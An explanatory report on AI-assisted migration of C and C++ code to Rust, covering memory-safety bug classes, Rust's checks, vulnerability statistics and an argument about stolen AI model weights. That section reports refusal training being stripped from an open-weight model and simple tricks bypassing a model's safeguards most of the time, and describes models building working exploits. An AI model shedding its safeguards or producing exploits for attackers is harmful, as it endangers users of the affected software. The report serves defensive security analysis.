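# AI-assisted migration of critical code to memory-safe languages

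## What is a memory-safety bug, and how does a language prevent it?

C and C++ date from the 1970s and 1980s, and programmers still use them for much critical software, including operating systems, web browsers, network equipment, and the controllers in cars and factories. Both languages leave memory management to the programmer, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data they shouldn't be able to access. Some other languages are designed to prevent these mistakes, and Rust is the main one for low-level software. Rewriting old code by hand is so expensive that most owners have not tried. AI systems can now translate C into Rust, so companies and governments have begun to ask whether they could migrate all their critical code.

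A memory-safety bug lets a program read or write memory it should not. A memory-safe language prevents these bugs by default, through its compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) or its runtime (support code that runs alongside the program). *The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, Lord's post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, cites figures that put memory-safety bugs at around 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities and around 70% of the serious ones in Google's Chromium browser.

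### How a C program handles memory

To a running program, memory is a long row of numbered bytes. The program keeps its data in two main regions, the stack and the heap. The stack holds the local variables of the functions currently running. Each function call adds a block to the top of the stack, and the block is removed when the function returns. The heap holds data whose size isn't known in advance or that must outlive the function that created it. To get heap memory, a C program calls `malloc`, which finds a free stretch and returns its address. When the program no longer needs that memory, it calls `free` to give it back.

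Managing memory manually is difficult because every allocation needs exactly one matching release, as the Rust documentation's *What Is Ownership?* explains. Forgetting the release wastes memory. Releasing too early leaves some other part of the program using memory that no longer belongs to it, and releasing twice is also a bug.

A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. In C, a pointer is in practice just a number. It doesn't record the size of the memory it points to or whether that memory is still in use, and the compiler normally adds no checks for either. *SoK* (2018), a survey of bug-finding tools, defines a program as memory safe if its pointers access only their intended objects, and only while those objects are valid. A memory-safety bug is therefore either spatial, when a pointer accesses memory outside its intended object, or temporal, when it accesses an object that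 is no longer valid.

### Out of bounds: a password check

A spatial error is an out-of-bounds access. The best-known form is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data (the buffer). Reading past the end can be just as bad. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, was an out-of-bounds read. The code did not check the length the sender stated for a message, so an attacker could send a short message, state a large length, and get back whatever sensitive data lay next in memory.

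Dan Wallach, a program manager at the US military's research agency, DARPA, gave a very small example of the writing case in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, his keynote at the 2026 NDSS security conference. The example is a C program that checks a password. It reserves eight bytes, `buff`, for the user's text and keeps a number, `success`, which starts at zero. The program copies the text into `buff`, compares `buff` with the right password, `s3cr8tpw`, and sets `success` to one if they match. Finally, it prints a welcome if `success` is anything other than zero.

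The trouble is in the copying. The standard function `strcpy` takes two addresses and no sizes. It copies byte after byte until it has copied the zero byte that marks the end of a C string, however far that takes it. Suppose the compiler has placed `success` directly after `buff`, which is a common arrangement although the C standard does not promise it. Then the outcome depends on the length of the text:

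| User's text | Bytes copied, with the end marker | What lands in `success` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hello` | 6 | nothing | no welcome |
| `s3cr8tpw` | 9 | a single zero | welcome |
| any longer text | 10 or more | characters from the text | welcome |

With the longer text, the comparison fails, as it should. But the program never resets `success` to zero, so the last test finds the user's own characters there and lets the user in. (A very long text may run on into something else that the program needs, and crash it.)

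In the middle row, even the right password overflows the buffer, because it has eight characters and the end marker makes nine. The overflow happens to do no harm, since the extra byte is a zero and lands on a flag that is already zero. A tester who tried only the right password and a short wrong one would not notice the bug.

### Use-after-free, double free and type confusion

Temporal errors usually involve heap memory. In a use-after-free, the program frees an object but keeps a pointer to it and later follows that pointer. By then, `malloc` may have allocated the same memory to another part of the program. Suppose a server frees a user's session record at logout, stores an uploaded file in the freed space, and then uses the old pointer to check whether the user is an administrator. The server now reads the result from the file. This is why, as *SoK* notes, the bug becomes exploitable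 once an attacker can reuse and control the freed region. In a double free, the program frees the same memory twice, which can corrupt the heap's bookkeeping so that `malloc` may allocate that memory for two independent uses at once.

Sources differ on how to classify some memory-safety bugs, such as reading memory before the program has written to it, though the difference matters little. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026), a thesis on memory-protecting hardware, puts these reads in their own category, while *DualGuard* (2026), which also concerns run-time protection, classifies them as temporal errors.

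In type confusion, a program creates a piece of data as one type and later handles it as another, incompatible type, according to *Access of Resource Using Incompatible Type ('Type Confusion')*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses. The bytes are in bounds and still valid, but the program misreads them. If it stores the number 42 and later treats those bytes as an address, it will read or write whatever is at byte 42 of memory.

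In C, all these errors lead to undefined behaviour, which means the standard "imposes no requirements" on what happens (Svoboda, *Educational Undefined Behavior White Paper*) and the compiled program may do anything. Compilers use this freedom to optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never occurs, so a bug can have no visible effect under one compiler version and appear under the next. By March 2026, the committee that maintains C had voted to remove 36 cases of undefined behaviour from the next edition of the standard (Uecker, 2026, *Ghosts and Demons*). But C pointers still don't carry a length, and programmers still have to call `free` at the right moment.

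These bugs are worse than ordinary ones because an attacker can do more with them. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues (2025) point out in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety* that one faulty line among millions can be enough to give an attacker total control of a system. This is because corrupted memory can lead the machine to run instructions of the attacker's choosing, at which point the rules of the programming language no longer apply.

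### What the Rust compiler checks

Wallach asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the password program in safe, idiomatic, simple Rust. Gemini's version has no fixed-size buffer and no flag. It receives the user's text as a Rust string, which consists of an address, a length and a capacity, and uses as much heap memory as the text needs. The program compares that string with the right password and prints the welcome if they match. If the user supplies no text, the program exits, whereas the C version would most likely crash.

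A careful C programmer could have written something similar, but Rust's guarantee also covers a clumsier translation that keeps both the eight-byte array and the flag. In safe Rust (Rust without unsafe blocks, which are discussed below), the program always has the array's length, and the compiler adds a check against it. An attempt to write a ninth byte fails that check, and the program stops with an error message without letting anyone in.

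*SafeFFI* (Braunsdorf, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language generally prevents out-of-bounds accesses. If the compiler knows an object's size, it can confirm before the program runs that an access stays within the object. If the size is known only at run time, the compiler generates a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the object's actual length.

Temporal errors call for something less familiar. Rust's answer is ownership, a set of rules that the compiler enforces:

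- Every value has an owner, which is a variable.
- It has only one owner at a time.
- When the owner goes out of scope (roughly, when the program leaves the block of code that declared it), Rust releases the value's memory.

Rust frees memory when the variable that owns it goes out of scope, so the programmer never calls `free`. Suppose a variable `s1` owns a string and the program assigns it to `s2`. Both variables now contain the same address, and if both freed the memory there, the result would be a double free. Rust prevents this by treating the assignment as a move. Ownership passes to `s2`, and `s1` is no longer valid. Any later line that uses `s1` causes a compile error, which the programmer must fix before the program can run.

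Moving ownership for every use would be tedious, so code can also borrow a value, which means using it through a reference without taking ownership. According to the Rust documentation's *Aliasing*, a value may have any number of read-only borrows, or one borrow that can change it, but never both at once. The compiler also tracks lifetimes, the spans of code over which references are valid, and rejects a program in which a reference could outlive the value it refers to.

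For example, a program might keep a pointer to the first item of a list and then add more items. When the list outgrows its memory, the library copies it to a larger block and frees the old one. In C or C++, the pointer now points to freed memory. Rust's compiler rejects this code because adding an item requires a borrow that can change the list, which isn't allowed while the reference to the first item, a read-only borrow, is still in use.

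Rust guards against type confusion in a similar way. A value that may be one of several types normally carries a tag recording which one it is, and the code must check the tag before it can access the contents. Most of Rust's memory-safety checks happen at compile time and add no runtime overhead. Bounds checks are the main exception.

### Unsafe blocks

A compiler that rejects every memory-unsafe program will also reject some safe ones. The Rust documentation's *Unsafe Rust* gives an example from the standard library, a function that splits one array into two parts that the caller can change independently. This is safe because the parts do not overlap, but the compiler rejects the code because it treats them as two borrows of the same array, both able to change it. The compiler also has no information about the hardware that some programs, such as operating systems, must work with directly.

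For such cases Rust has the unsafe block, a marked stretch of code that permits five extra operations. Code inside it can follow a raw pointer (one without guarantees, like a pointer in C), call a function marked unsafe, use a global variable that can change, access the fields of a union (memory that can hold any of several types, with no tag to show which), and implement an unsafe trait (an interface with promises the compiler cannot verify). The compiler still makes all its other checks, but the programmer must guarantee that these five operations are sound. In the array example, the library provides an ordinary function that safe code can call. The function first checks that the split point lies within the array, then builds the two parts from raw pointers.

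A reviewer looking for a memory-safety bug in Rust can start with the unsafe blocks, whereas in C any line that touches a pointer could be the cause. The bug should trace back to an unsafe block, even though the damage may appear far away in safe code. Watson and colleagues observe that some components, including Rust's own standard library, need unsafe code, and that assurance for it depends mostly on people reading the code.

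### Calls into C

Few large programs can switch languages all at once, so new Rust code has to work with old C code for a long time. The two connect through a foreign function interface (FFI), the boundary where code in one language calls code in another. The Rust compiler cannot check the C code or verify the programmer's description of each C function, so these calls normally need an unsafe block.

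The C and Rust code in a program share memory, so an overflow in the C code can overwrite data that belongs to the Rust code. A program that is 90% Rust is still exposed to bugs in the remaining C code.

A subtler problem can arise between C and Rust code even when neither side has a bug of its own and neither compiler reports a problem. The anonymous paper *"Rewrite it in Rust" Considered Harmful?* (2023) gives an example. A C function takes two pointers, `a` and `b`, and adds the number at `b` to the number at `a`, twice. If both pointers lead to the same variable, and it contains 10, the first addition makes it 20 and the second makes it 40. A programmer then rewrites the function in safe Rust. Under Rust's borrowing rule, a reference that can change a value never coincides with one that reads it, so the compiler may merge the two additions into one that adds twice the number at `b` to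 the number at `a`. If it does, C code that still passes the same variable for both gets 30. If the program uses the result as the size of a buffer, it reserves 30 bytes where the rest of the code expects 40, causing an overflow that the original did not have.

The example is contrived, as the paper notes, but it illustrates the general point that Rust's guarantees depend on rules C callers have never had to follow. The same paper describes rusTLS, a Rust library for encrypted connections that C programs can use. The C program has to call a special function to release certain objects. If it calls that function twice, it causes a double free inside the Rust library, which cannot reliably detect the error. The safety of a piece-by-piece migration therefore depends on where the boundaries between Rust and C fall, as well as on how much code has moved.

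### Why Rust, when Java and Go already exist

Memory safety is much older than Rust. Most modern languages have it, and the Internet Society's *Memory Safety* (2023) lists C#, Go, Java, Python and Swift among others. Java and Go use a garbage collector, a part of the runtime that periodically finds memory the program can no longer reach and releases it. The programmer never frees memory, so use-after-free and double-free bugs do not arise. Bounds checks prevent buffer overflows.

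Garbage collection uses extra memory and processor time, sometimes at moments the programmer did not choose. That is usually acceptable for web services and business applications, but it makes garbage collection a poor fit for an operating-system kernel or the firmware of a small device. Watson and colleagues write that developers of low-level and performance-critical software had no memory-safe language to use until Rust became a practical option. An engineer at Mozilla began work on Rust in 2006, and version 1.0 came out in 2015. Rust needs no garbage collector, its speed and memory use are close to C's, and it works alongside existing C code, so a team can replace one component at a time.

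Garbage-collected languages also depend on C and C++, since the runtimes of Java, JavaScript and Python are often written in those two languages. The JavaScript engine in a web browser routinely runs untrusted code.

Data races leave a gap in Go's memory safety. A data race occurs when two threads (parts of a program that run at the same time) use the same memory without coordination and at least one of them writes. *Off to the Races* (Cox, 2010) described the gap soon after the language appeared, and *There is no memory safety without thread safety* (Jung, 2025) showed that it remained. Some Go values consist of two addresses, one for the data and one that identifies its type. In Jung's program, one thread repeatedly replaces such a value while another reads it. Eventually a read happens between the two updates and returns the data of one type with the label of the other. The program then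 uses the number 42 as an address and crashes. Java's designers made sure that a race can yield stale data but never an invalid pointer. Rust's borrowing rule prevents data races in safe code.

Jung concludes that, strictly speaking, Go is not memory-safe, and that what matters is whether a language rules out undefined behaviour. He has a point about the definition, but he also grants that Go is far closer to the safe languages than to C, and that data races are plausibly less useful to attackers than plain overflows. Counting Go as memory-safe, as is usual, therefore does little harm.

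### What memory safety does not cover

A memory-safe program can still be wrong. *What Unsafe Rust Can Do*, a page in the Rust documentation, lists race conditions, memory leaks and deleting the production database among the things that count as safe in Rust.

The Rust version of the password program, for example, cannot overflow, but the password is still in the source code, and anyone who obtains the program can probably find it. Compilers do not reject weak or exposed credentials, or checks that test the wrong condition. Memory safety also does not prevent injection attacks, in which an attacker supplies text that another system, such as a database, runs as a command. These attacks need no memory error, because the text stays within the memory allocated for it.

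Most denial of service (attacks or faults that make a system unavailable) also remains possible. Wallach mentions the JSON library Jansson, in which an attacker could slow the program down by choosing inputs that all collided in the same lookup table, an attack that would work in any language. Rust's checks also add a few ways for a program to stop, since a program that fails one usually halts. An outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025 came from Rust code that tried to use a value that was not there. The equivalent mistake in C is following a null pointer, which is undefined behaviour.

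Rust does not reliably prevent integer overflow, where a sum too large for the space reserved for it wraps around to a small number. In C, programs often use the wrong number as the size of a buffer and then write past the end. Safe Rust can produce the same wrong number, but its bounds checks compare each access with the buffer's actual size and so prevent the program from writing past the end.

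## Why would rewriting software help against a stolen AI model?

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. An attacker who copies the weights has a stolen model and can run it on their own computers, beyond the developer's reach. By then it is too late to guard the weights better. If the model is good at hacking, what still matters is how many flaws it can find in the software everyone else runs. The argument for rewriting that software in memory-safe languages has five premises:

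1. A thief runs the model without refusals, monitoring or account bans.
2. The model finds and exploits flaws cheaply.
3. Patching removes one flaw at a time, and the attacker needs only one that is left.
4. Removing a whole class of flaw works however capable the model becomes.
5. AI makes that removal affordable.

If these hold, the owners of critical software can take away many of a thief's targets in advance, without knowing who the thief will be or which model they will steal.

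### What a thief can do that a customer cannot

Customers use a closed model through its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, ban accounts and block requests, including with classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers). These safeguards depend on controlling access, so they stop working once the weights are out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains this for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the same is true of a stolen copy. Refusal training stays in the weights, but anyone who holds them can often undo it easily. After the Chinese company Z.ai released its small model GLM 5.3-flash, a group called DealignAI published a version with the refusals removed. The group reported that this version scored 0% on a standard test of whether models refuse harmful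 requests, according to the blogger jyn in *a year to fix security*.

The research institute RAND writes in a report on protecting model weights that theft would give an attacker "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Lisa Thiergart makes the same point in the talk *Security* and adds that the developer loses control over who uses the model. This premise is the least doubtful of the five. The thief would have to supply the hardware, and a leading closed model probably needs far more than the $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment that runs GLM 5.3-flash, but a state could obtain it.

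### How cheap are exploits?

The best evidence on cost comes from the research group Epoch AI. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM 5.3, the larger open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. The model attacked Firefox during the patch gap, the time between Mozilla's publishing a security fix and shipping it to users. It worked out the flaws from the fixes and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 of computing per version. Each attempt had up to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12.

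Exploits are already cheap for Firefox, but the $1,000 excludes preparation, such as building a realistic test environment. Including that work, Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on Firefox. It spent around $100,000 on Google's Chrome without getting a working attack, though Ament and colleagues caution that a better model or better prompts might succeed.

AISI measured a different kind of attack, a 32-step intrusion into a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM 5.3. However, GLM-5.2 stalled at around the eleventh step, and the network had no active defenders.

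An attacker who can steal the weights of a leading model is unlikely to be an opportunist, and has probably already spent more on the theft than any exploit would cost. Such an attacker may therefore want new exploits, though some security specialists doubt that attackers do. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, writes that opportunistic criminals still do well out of flaws that are years old, and that he has seen no rise in the use of new ones. He may well be right about those criminals.

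### One flaw at a time

A patch protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April 2026 and released only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. The model built 8 working exploits from them. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 Windows kernel patches, without the kernel's source code. These attacks gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

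The pseudonymous blogger xlr8harder takes the opposing view in *Secure Everything*, arguing that the number of exploitable bugs is "enormous but finite" and that routine AI audits could remove most of the ones that matter. Mozilla's experience gives this some support. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, once it had access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months.

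Yet the Epoch AI attacks came five months after that clean-up, and those on the most recent Firefox versions used an unpublished flaw as well as the ones in the patches. The number of bugs may be finite at any given time, but programmers keep adding code, which can introduce new ones.

The same attacks also suggest that it is too simple to say an attacker needs "only one" flaw. Firefox has several layers of protection, so GLM 5.3 had to chain flaws together, and fixing any one of them stops the attack. When Mozilla patched the unpublished flaw on 27 October, it made the next attack of this kind harder. The premise is more accurate for software with weaker defenses, where a single overflow may be enough.

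### Removing the whole class

A more capable model is better at finding bugs. But a bounds check stops an out-of-bounds write however capable the attacker is, because safe Rust offers no operation that can write out of bounds.

This guarantee is the argument's main appeal, but it assumes a correct compiler and does not cover unsafe blocks or leftover C code. A capable model would concentrate on those places or look for flaws unrelated to memory.

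AI is also lowering the cost that has so far deterred most owners from rewriting their software. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team used AI to replace the C code of giflib, a library that reads GIF images, with Rust that runs about as fast. People still had to oversee the translation. Giflib is also only one small library, and the argument holds only if the same approach works for thousands.

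### The Great Refactor

The most developed plan for doing this at scale is *The Great Refactor* (August 2025), which Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry wrote for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. It proposes using AI to rewrite 100 million lines of open-source code in Rust before 2030. Bradley and Sastry estimate that this would cost about $100 million and save about $2 billion.

They focus on open-source libraries because thousands of companies depend on them and few pay for their upkeep. No single company has enough reason to secure code that they all share. Dnsmasq, for example, is a networking program found in most versions of Linux and in many home routers. It had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed overflows that let attackers run their own code on affected devices.

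The project would choose libraries by weighing their popularity, state of maintenance, importance to security and difficulty of translation. An ideal candidate would be a library that widely used software depends on, that has few maintainers or little funding, and that has enough tests to show whether a translation is correct. These criteria can conflict, since a library with one volunteer is less likely to have thorough tests. Bradley and Sastry suggest starting with parsers (code that reads files and messages), network protocols and system utilities, where some of the worst flaws have occurred.

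A focused research organization would do the work. This is a non-profit with a single technical goal and a fixed lifetime, here three to five years. Bradley and Sastry prefer this to another DARPA project or a new government team because it could hire more easily, take private money and change direction as AI improves. They expect the work to need little basic research. The organization would use the best available models, build automated checks that go beyond ordinary tests and fuzzing, and have experts review the results. It would also help maintainers adopt the new code and press Linux distributions to include it. The US government would provide $50–75 million over five years, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon would contribute roughly 30–40% of the total.

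The detailed budget totals $98.15 million, including $69.9 million for staff, $10 million for grants to maintainers and only $5 million for AI services. Fifteen of the 43 staff would be Rust engineers who validate translations. If they split 100 million lines over five years, each would have to validate about 1.3 million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody can review code carefully at that rate, so the plan depends on automating nearly all of the checking. Bradley and Sastry say the main bottleneck is now human review rather than translation.

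They concede four limits:

- Attackers will shift to other methods, particularly social engineering (tricking people).
- AI may make mistakes that even extensive tests miss.
- Organizations may not install the new versions, and critical infrastructure often runs old software.
- Maintainers who don't know Rust may not want a Rust library.

The limit on installation matters most here, because a rewritten library protects nobody who still runs the old one.

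More than a year later, nobody appears to have funded or started the project. IFP's web edition of *The Great Refactor* carries a note that the projects in its series "need people to build them". IEEE Spectrum's *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software* lists finding the $100 million among the remaining challenges.

### From AI-armed attackers to stolen weights

Bradley and Sastry base their argument on the threat from hostile states and criminals using whatever AI tools they can get. They never mention stolen weights, and hardly anyone seems to have proposed their plan in print as an answer to theft.

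In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that restricting access to capable models only buys time, because open-weight models will improve and states such as China may build the same capabilities or steal them. They are referring to theft by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers without access to its weights. They conclude that governments should use the time to strengthen defenders, beginning with essential services and the software that many sectors share. Their list of defences includes automated patching and faster incident response but not memory-safe code. jyn does include memory-safe languages, and asks programmers to stop writing new code in C and C++, but bases the argument on open-weight models rather than theft.

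Specialists in weight security mostly try to prevent theft. The speaker in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, from the research group Palisade, thinks companies are failing at this but calls the problem "quite solvable", with no new science required. If that is right, spending on weight security may do more against theft than spending on rewriting libraries. Securing weights would not help against capable models that anyone can already download.

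### What does theft add?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Jaeho Lee and Barry, October 2026) compares open and closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165, and the leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Some of these figures are based on only a few tests.

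Government testers had reported a shorter lag that summer. AISI put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's figure arises because Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI compared release dates. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was four or five months behind the closed models nearest to it.

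An attacker who misses the chance to steal a model can wait about half a year and download something similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but the Epoch AI team also met no refusals when it used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox.

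Some commentators think this settles the matter. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, backs the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies' view that nobody can now keep such abilities from bad actors. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, writes that GPT-5.5, already on general sale, was comparable to Mythos Preview, and that the company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his claim that a leak of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends without changing the kind of risk. After a run of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous.

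Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that stealing a released model gains an attacker little if open models lag it by only a couple of months, and that an unreleased model is worth more. Someone who stole an unreleased model could secretly be further ahead of open models than that lag suggests. Testers would never see the stolen copy, whereas they can examine an open-weight model as soon as it appears and warn everyone.

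Rewritten code can help against a stolen model only if it is already in use when the theft happens. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders to prepare, but a thief who takes a model as soon as it is finished leaves them no time. Even the full lag would be too short for migration, since Bradley and Sastry allow three to five years for their project.

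## How many vulnerabilities does leaving C and C++ remove?

CISA and most supporters of migration quote a figure of about 70%. It comes from counts at Microsoft and Google that are several years old and cover the companies' own products. Android has since reduced memory-safety bugs to less than 20% of its vulnerabilities, largely by writing new code in safer languages. In curl, a widely used C program for transferring data, the share was 17% in 2026 without any change of language. How much a project would gain depends on what its software does and how its developers count vulnerabilities.

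### Where the 70% comes from

Microsoft's security response centre has assessed every vulnerability reported in the company's products since 2004. Each year, about 70% of those that receive a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) are memory-safety bugs, according to Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019). Later slides by Matt Miller, the Microsoft engineer behind the analysis, cover 2006 to 2019 (Microsoft, 2020). The number of vulnerabilities grew severalfold over those years, but the memory-safety share stayed around 70%. In 2019, about 450 out of 670 were memory-safety bugs. Out-of-bounds heap access was the most common kind, followed by use-after-free, type confusion and the use of uninitialised memory.

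Google's figure comes from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. The project's page on memory safety covers 912 security bugs of high or critical severity, found since 2015 in the version that ordinary users run. Around 70% were memory-safety bugs, and half of those were use-after-free bugs.

The two companies reached the same 70% figure even though Microsoft counted every CVE and Chromium counted only serious bugs. Other counts vary more. Miller's slides list 66% for iOS 12, 72% for macOS 10.14, about 90% for Android and about 60% for high-severity flaws in Chrome, ten points below Chromium's own figure. All of these are large systems containing a lot of C or C++, so 70% is a fair summary only for software of that kind.

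The counts also include only the flaws that somebody found. Fuzzers, which feed a program machine-generated input and watch for crashes, are much better at finding memory errors than at detecting that a program has given access to the wrong person. Heavy fuzzing may therefore have raised memory errors' share of the counts while it was under way, and lowered that share later in projects that fixed what the fuzzers found.

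### What happened at Android

Android offers the best evidence of what happens when a large project changes languages. Around 2019, its developers began shifting new code to memory-safe languages, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust, while leaving most of the old C and C++ in place. Google has published the results on its security blog (Google 2022; Google 2024; Vander Stoep 2025, *Rust in Android*).

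| Year | Memory-safety bugs | Share of Android's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected) | 24% |
| 2025 | no count given | under 20% |

Android is commonly said to have gone from 223 memory-safety bugs a year to fewer than 50. This fits Google's 2024 count, which it projected from the 27 bugs it had listed by September. Vander Stoep published the memory-safety share of 2025 vulnerabilities in November, before the year was over, but expected it to change little because Android's patches follow a 90-day window.

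The share of memory-safety bugs can fall because there are fewer of them or because there are more bugs of other kinds, and at first both happened in Android. Dividing the memory-safety counts by their shares gives totals of roughly 290 vulnerabilities in 2019, 240 in 2022 and 150 in 2024. The number unrelated to memory safety therefore rose from about 70 to 150 before falling to around 115. Google wrote in 2022 that Android's security bulletin had listed around 20 vulnerabilities a month for four years, even as memory-safety bugs declined.

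The vulnerabilities had become less severe, though. In 2022 memory-safety bugs made up 36% of the vulnerabilities in the bulletin but 86% of the critical ones and 89% of those an attacker could exploit remotely. Over the preceding few years, they had also accounted for 78% of the Android vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have used. Google's explanation is that a typical permissions bug exposes one particular resource, usually to code already running on the device, while a memory-safety bug can give an attacker everything the affected process can reach, including a way to attack other processes.

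The series cannot prove that the change of language caused the decline, because there was no comparison version of Android whose developers kept writing C++. Google itself warns that correlation isn't necessarily causation. In the same years, it also added a hardened memory allocator called Scudo, introduced several tools that detect memory errors, and fuzzed more of its old code. But it argues that other projects adopted such tools without seeing a comparable shift in their bugs, and that the share of memory-safety bugs closely followed the share of new code in unsafe languages.

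That is a good argument, and the decline is so large that it is hard to attribute to the tools alone. But the series doesn't show exactly how much of the decline is due to them.

The counts also depend on how hard people look for vulnerabilities. In 2023, the number of reports was unusually high, and the number of memory-safety bugs rose slightly. By 2026, far more people were looking, with help from AI. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) describes a single monthly update with about ten times as many fixes as the old average. Google's published counts stop before this surge.

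The main limitation of the Android evidence for AI-assisted migration is that Android did not migrate its old code. Google said its goal was to write new code in safe languages, not to convert existing C and C++ to Rust. Android's results come from good engineers writing new Rust. A machine translation that keeps the C code's structure, and needs many unsafe blocks to do so, could turn out worse.

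### How safe is Android's Rust?

Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical density for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. Google calls this a more than 1,000-fold reduction, though the two figures, taken literally, give a 5,000-fold reduction.

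The one bug was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads AVIF images. Google fixed it before any public release. The Scudo allocator would have made the bug unexploitable because it puts inaccessible guard pages around large blocks of memory, and an overflow that reaches a guard page crashes the program.

If bugs turn up at random, finding one in 5 million lines of Rust is compatible with a true density of up to about 1.1 per million (the top of a 95% interval), which is still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++. Comparability is a bigger worry than chance. People have had many more years to find bugs in the C and C++ code. In 2022, Google's examples of components with more than one vulnerability per thousand lines were media, Bluetooth and NFC (short-range radio), all of which handle data from outside. The Rust code also benefited from newer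 designs and closer review. These differences might explain a factor of ten, but hardly a factor of 1,000.

About 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as buggy as the old C and C++, they would contain around 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests the number is so low because unsafe blocks leave most of Rust's checks on, programmers wrap them in small safe interfaces, and reviewers read them with extra care. Code that an AI system translates in bulk would get the first benefit automatically, but not necessarily the other two.

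### Why curl's share is so much lower

Curl is on more than 30 billion devices, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI tools for finding bugs. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, labels a vulnerability a "C mistake" if a memory-safe language would probably have prevented it. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, Stenberg (2026) counts 14 C mistakes among the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed by mid-November, or 17.3%, so a Rust version would probably still have had the other 67.

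Stenberg doesn't believe in rewriting software in any language, so he is not a neutral judge. But curl publishes the mark for each flaw, and anyone can dispute it.

He does not give the severity of the 14, which matters given what Android found. The project rates its vulnerabilities low, medium, high or critical, and its public records allow a partial check. Of the 21 newest entries on curl's list in early September 2026, four are C mistakes, all of them use-after-free bugs rated low. Three other entries are rated medium, and none of those is a C mistake. They could make curl leak an old proxy password, leak login state to a different site, or reuse a connection that belonged to another user. The medium flaws that curl published in January concerned certificates and encryption settings. A buffer over-read that curl disclosed in October was also rated low.

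Curl also announced a more serious flaw in October. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, said the project would release its next version several weeks early because of this flaw, only the third since 2021 to be rated high. Under certain conditions it allowed an attacker to run code remotely, according to *データ転送ライブラリ「curl」に特定の条件でリモートからコードを実行される脆弱性* (2026), from the Japanese software site 窓の杜. Remote code execution is a typical result of memory corruption, though other mistakes can cause it too. If this flaw is among the 14, they include the most serious one curl had announced all year.

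Curl's previous high-severity flaw, from 2023, could lead to a heap buffer overflow. The only two critical flaws in its records, from 2000 and 2013, were both buffer overflows caused by C mistakes. Most of the 14 may well be minor, but given this history, 17.3% probably understates how much danger a memory-safe curl would have avoided.

Much of the gap between curl and the 70% projects comes from differences in which flaws are counted. Android's bulletin and Chromium's 912 bugs include only high and critical flaws, while Stenberg counts flaws of every severity. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) puts more than 90% of the reports that curl received in recent years below high severity. If Stenberg counted only high and critical flaws, as Google does, nearly all of the 81 would be excluded, leaving too few for a meaningful percentage.

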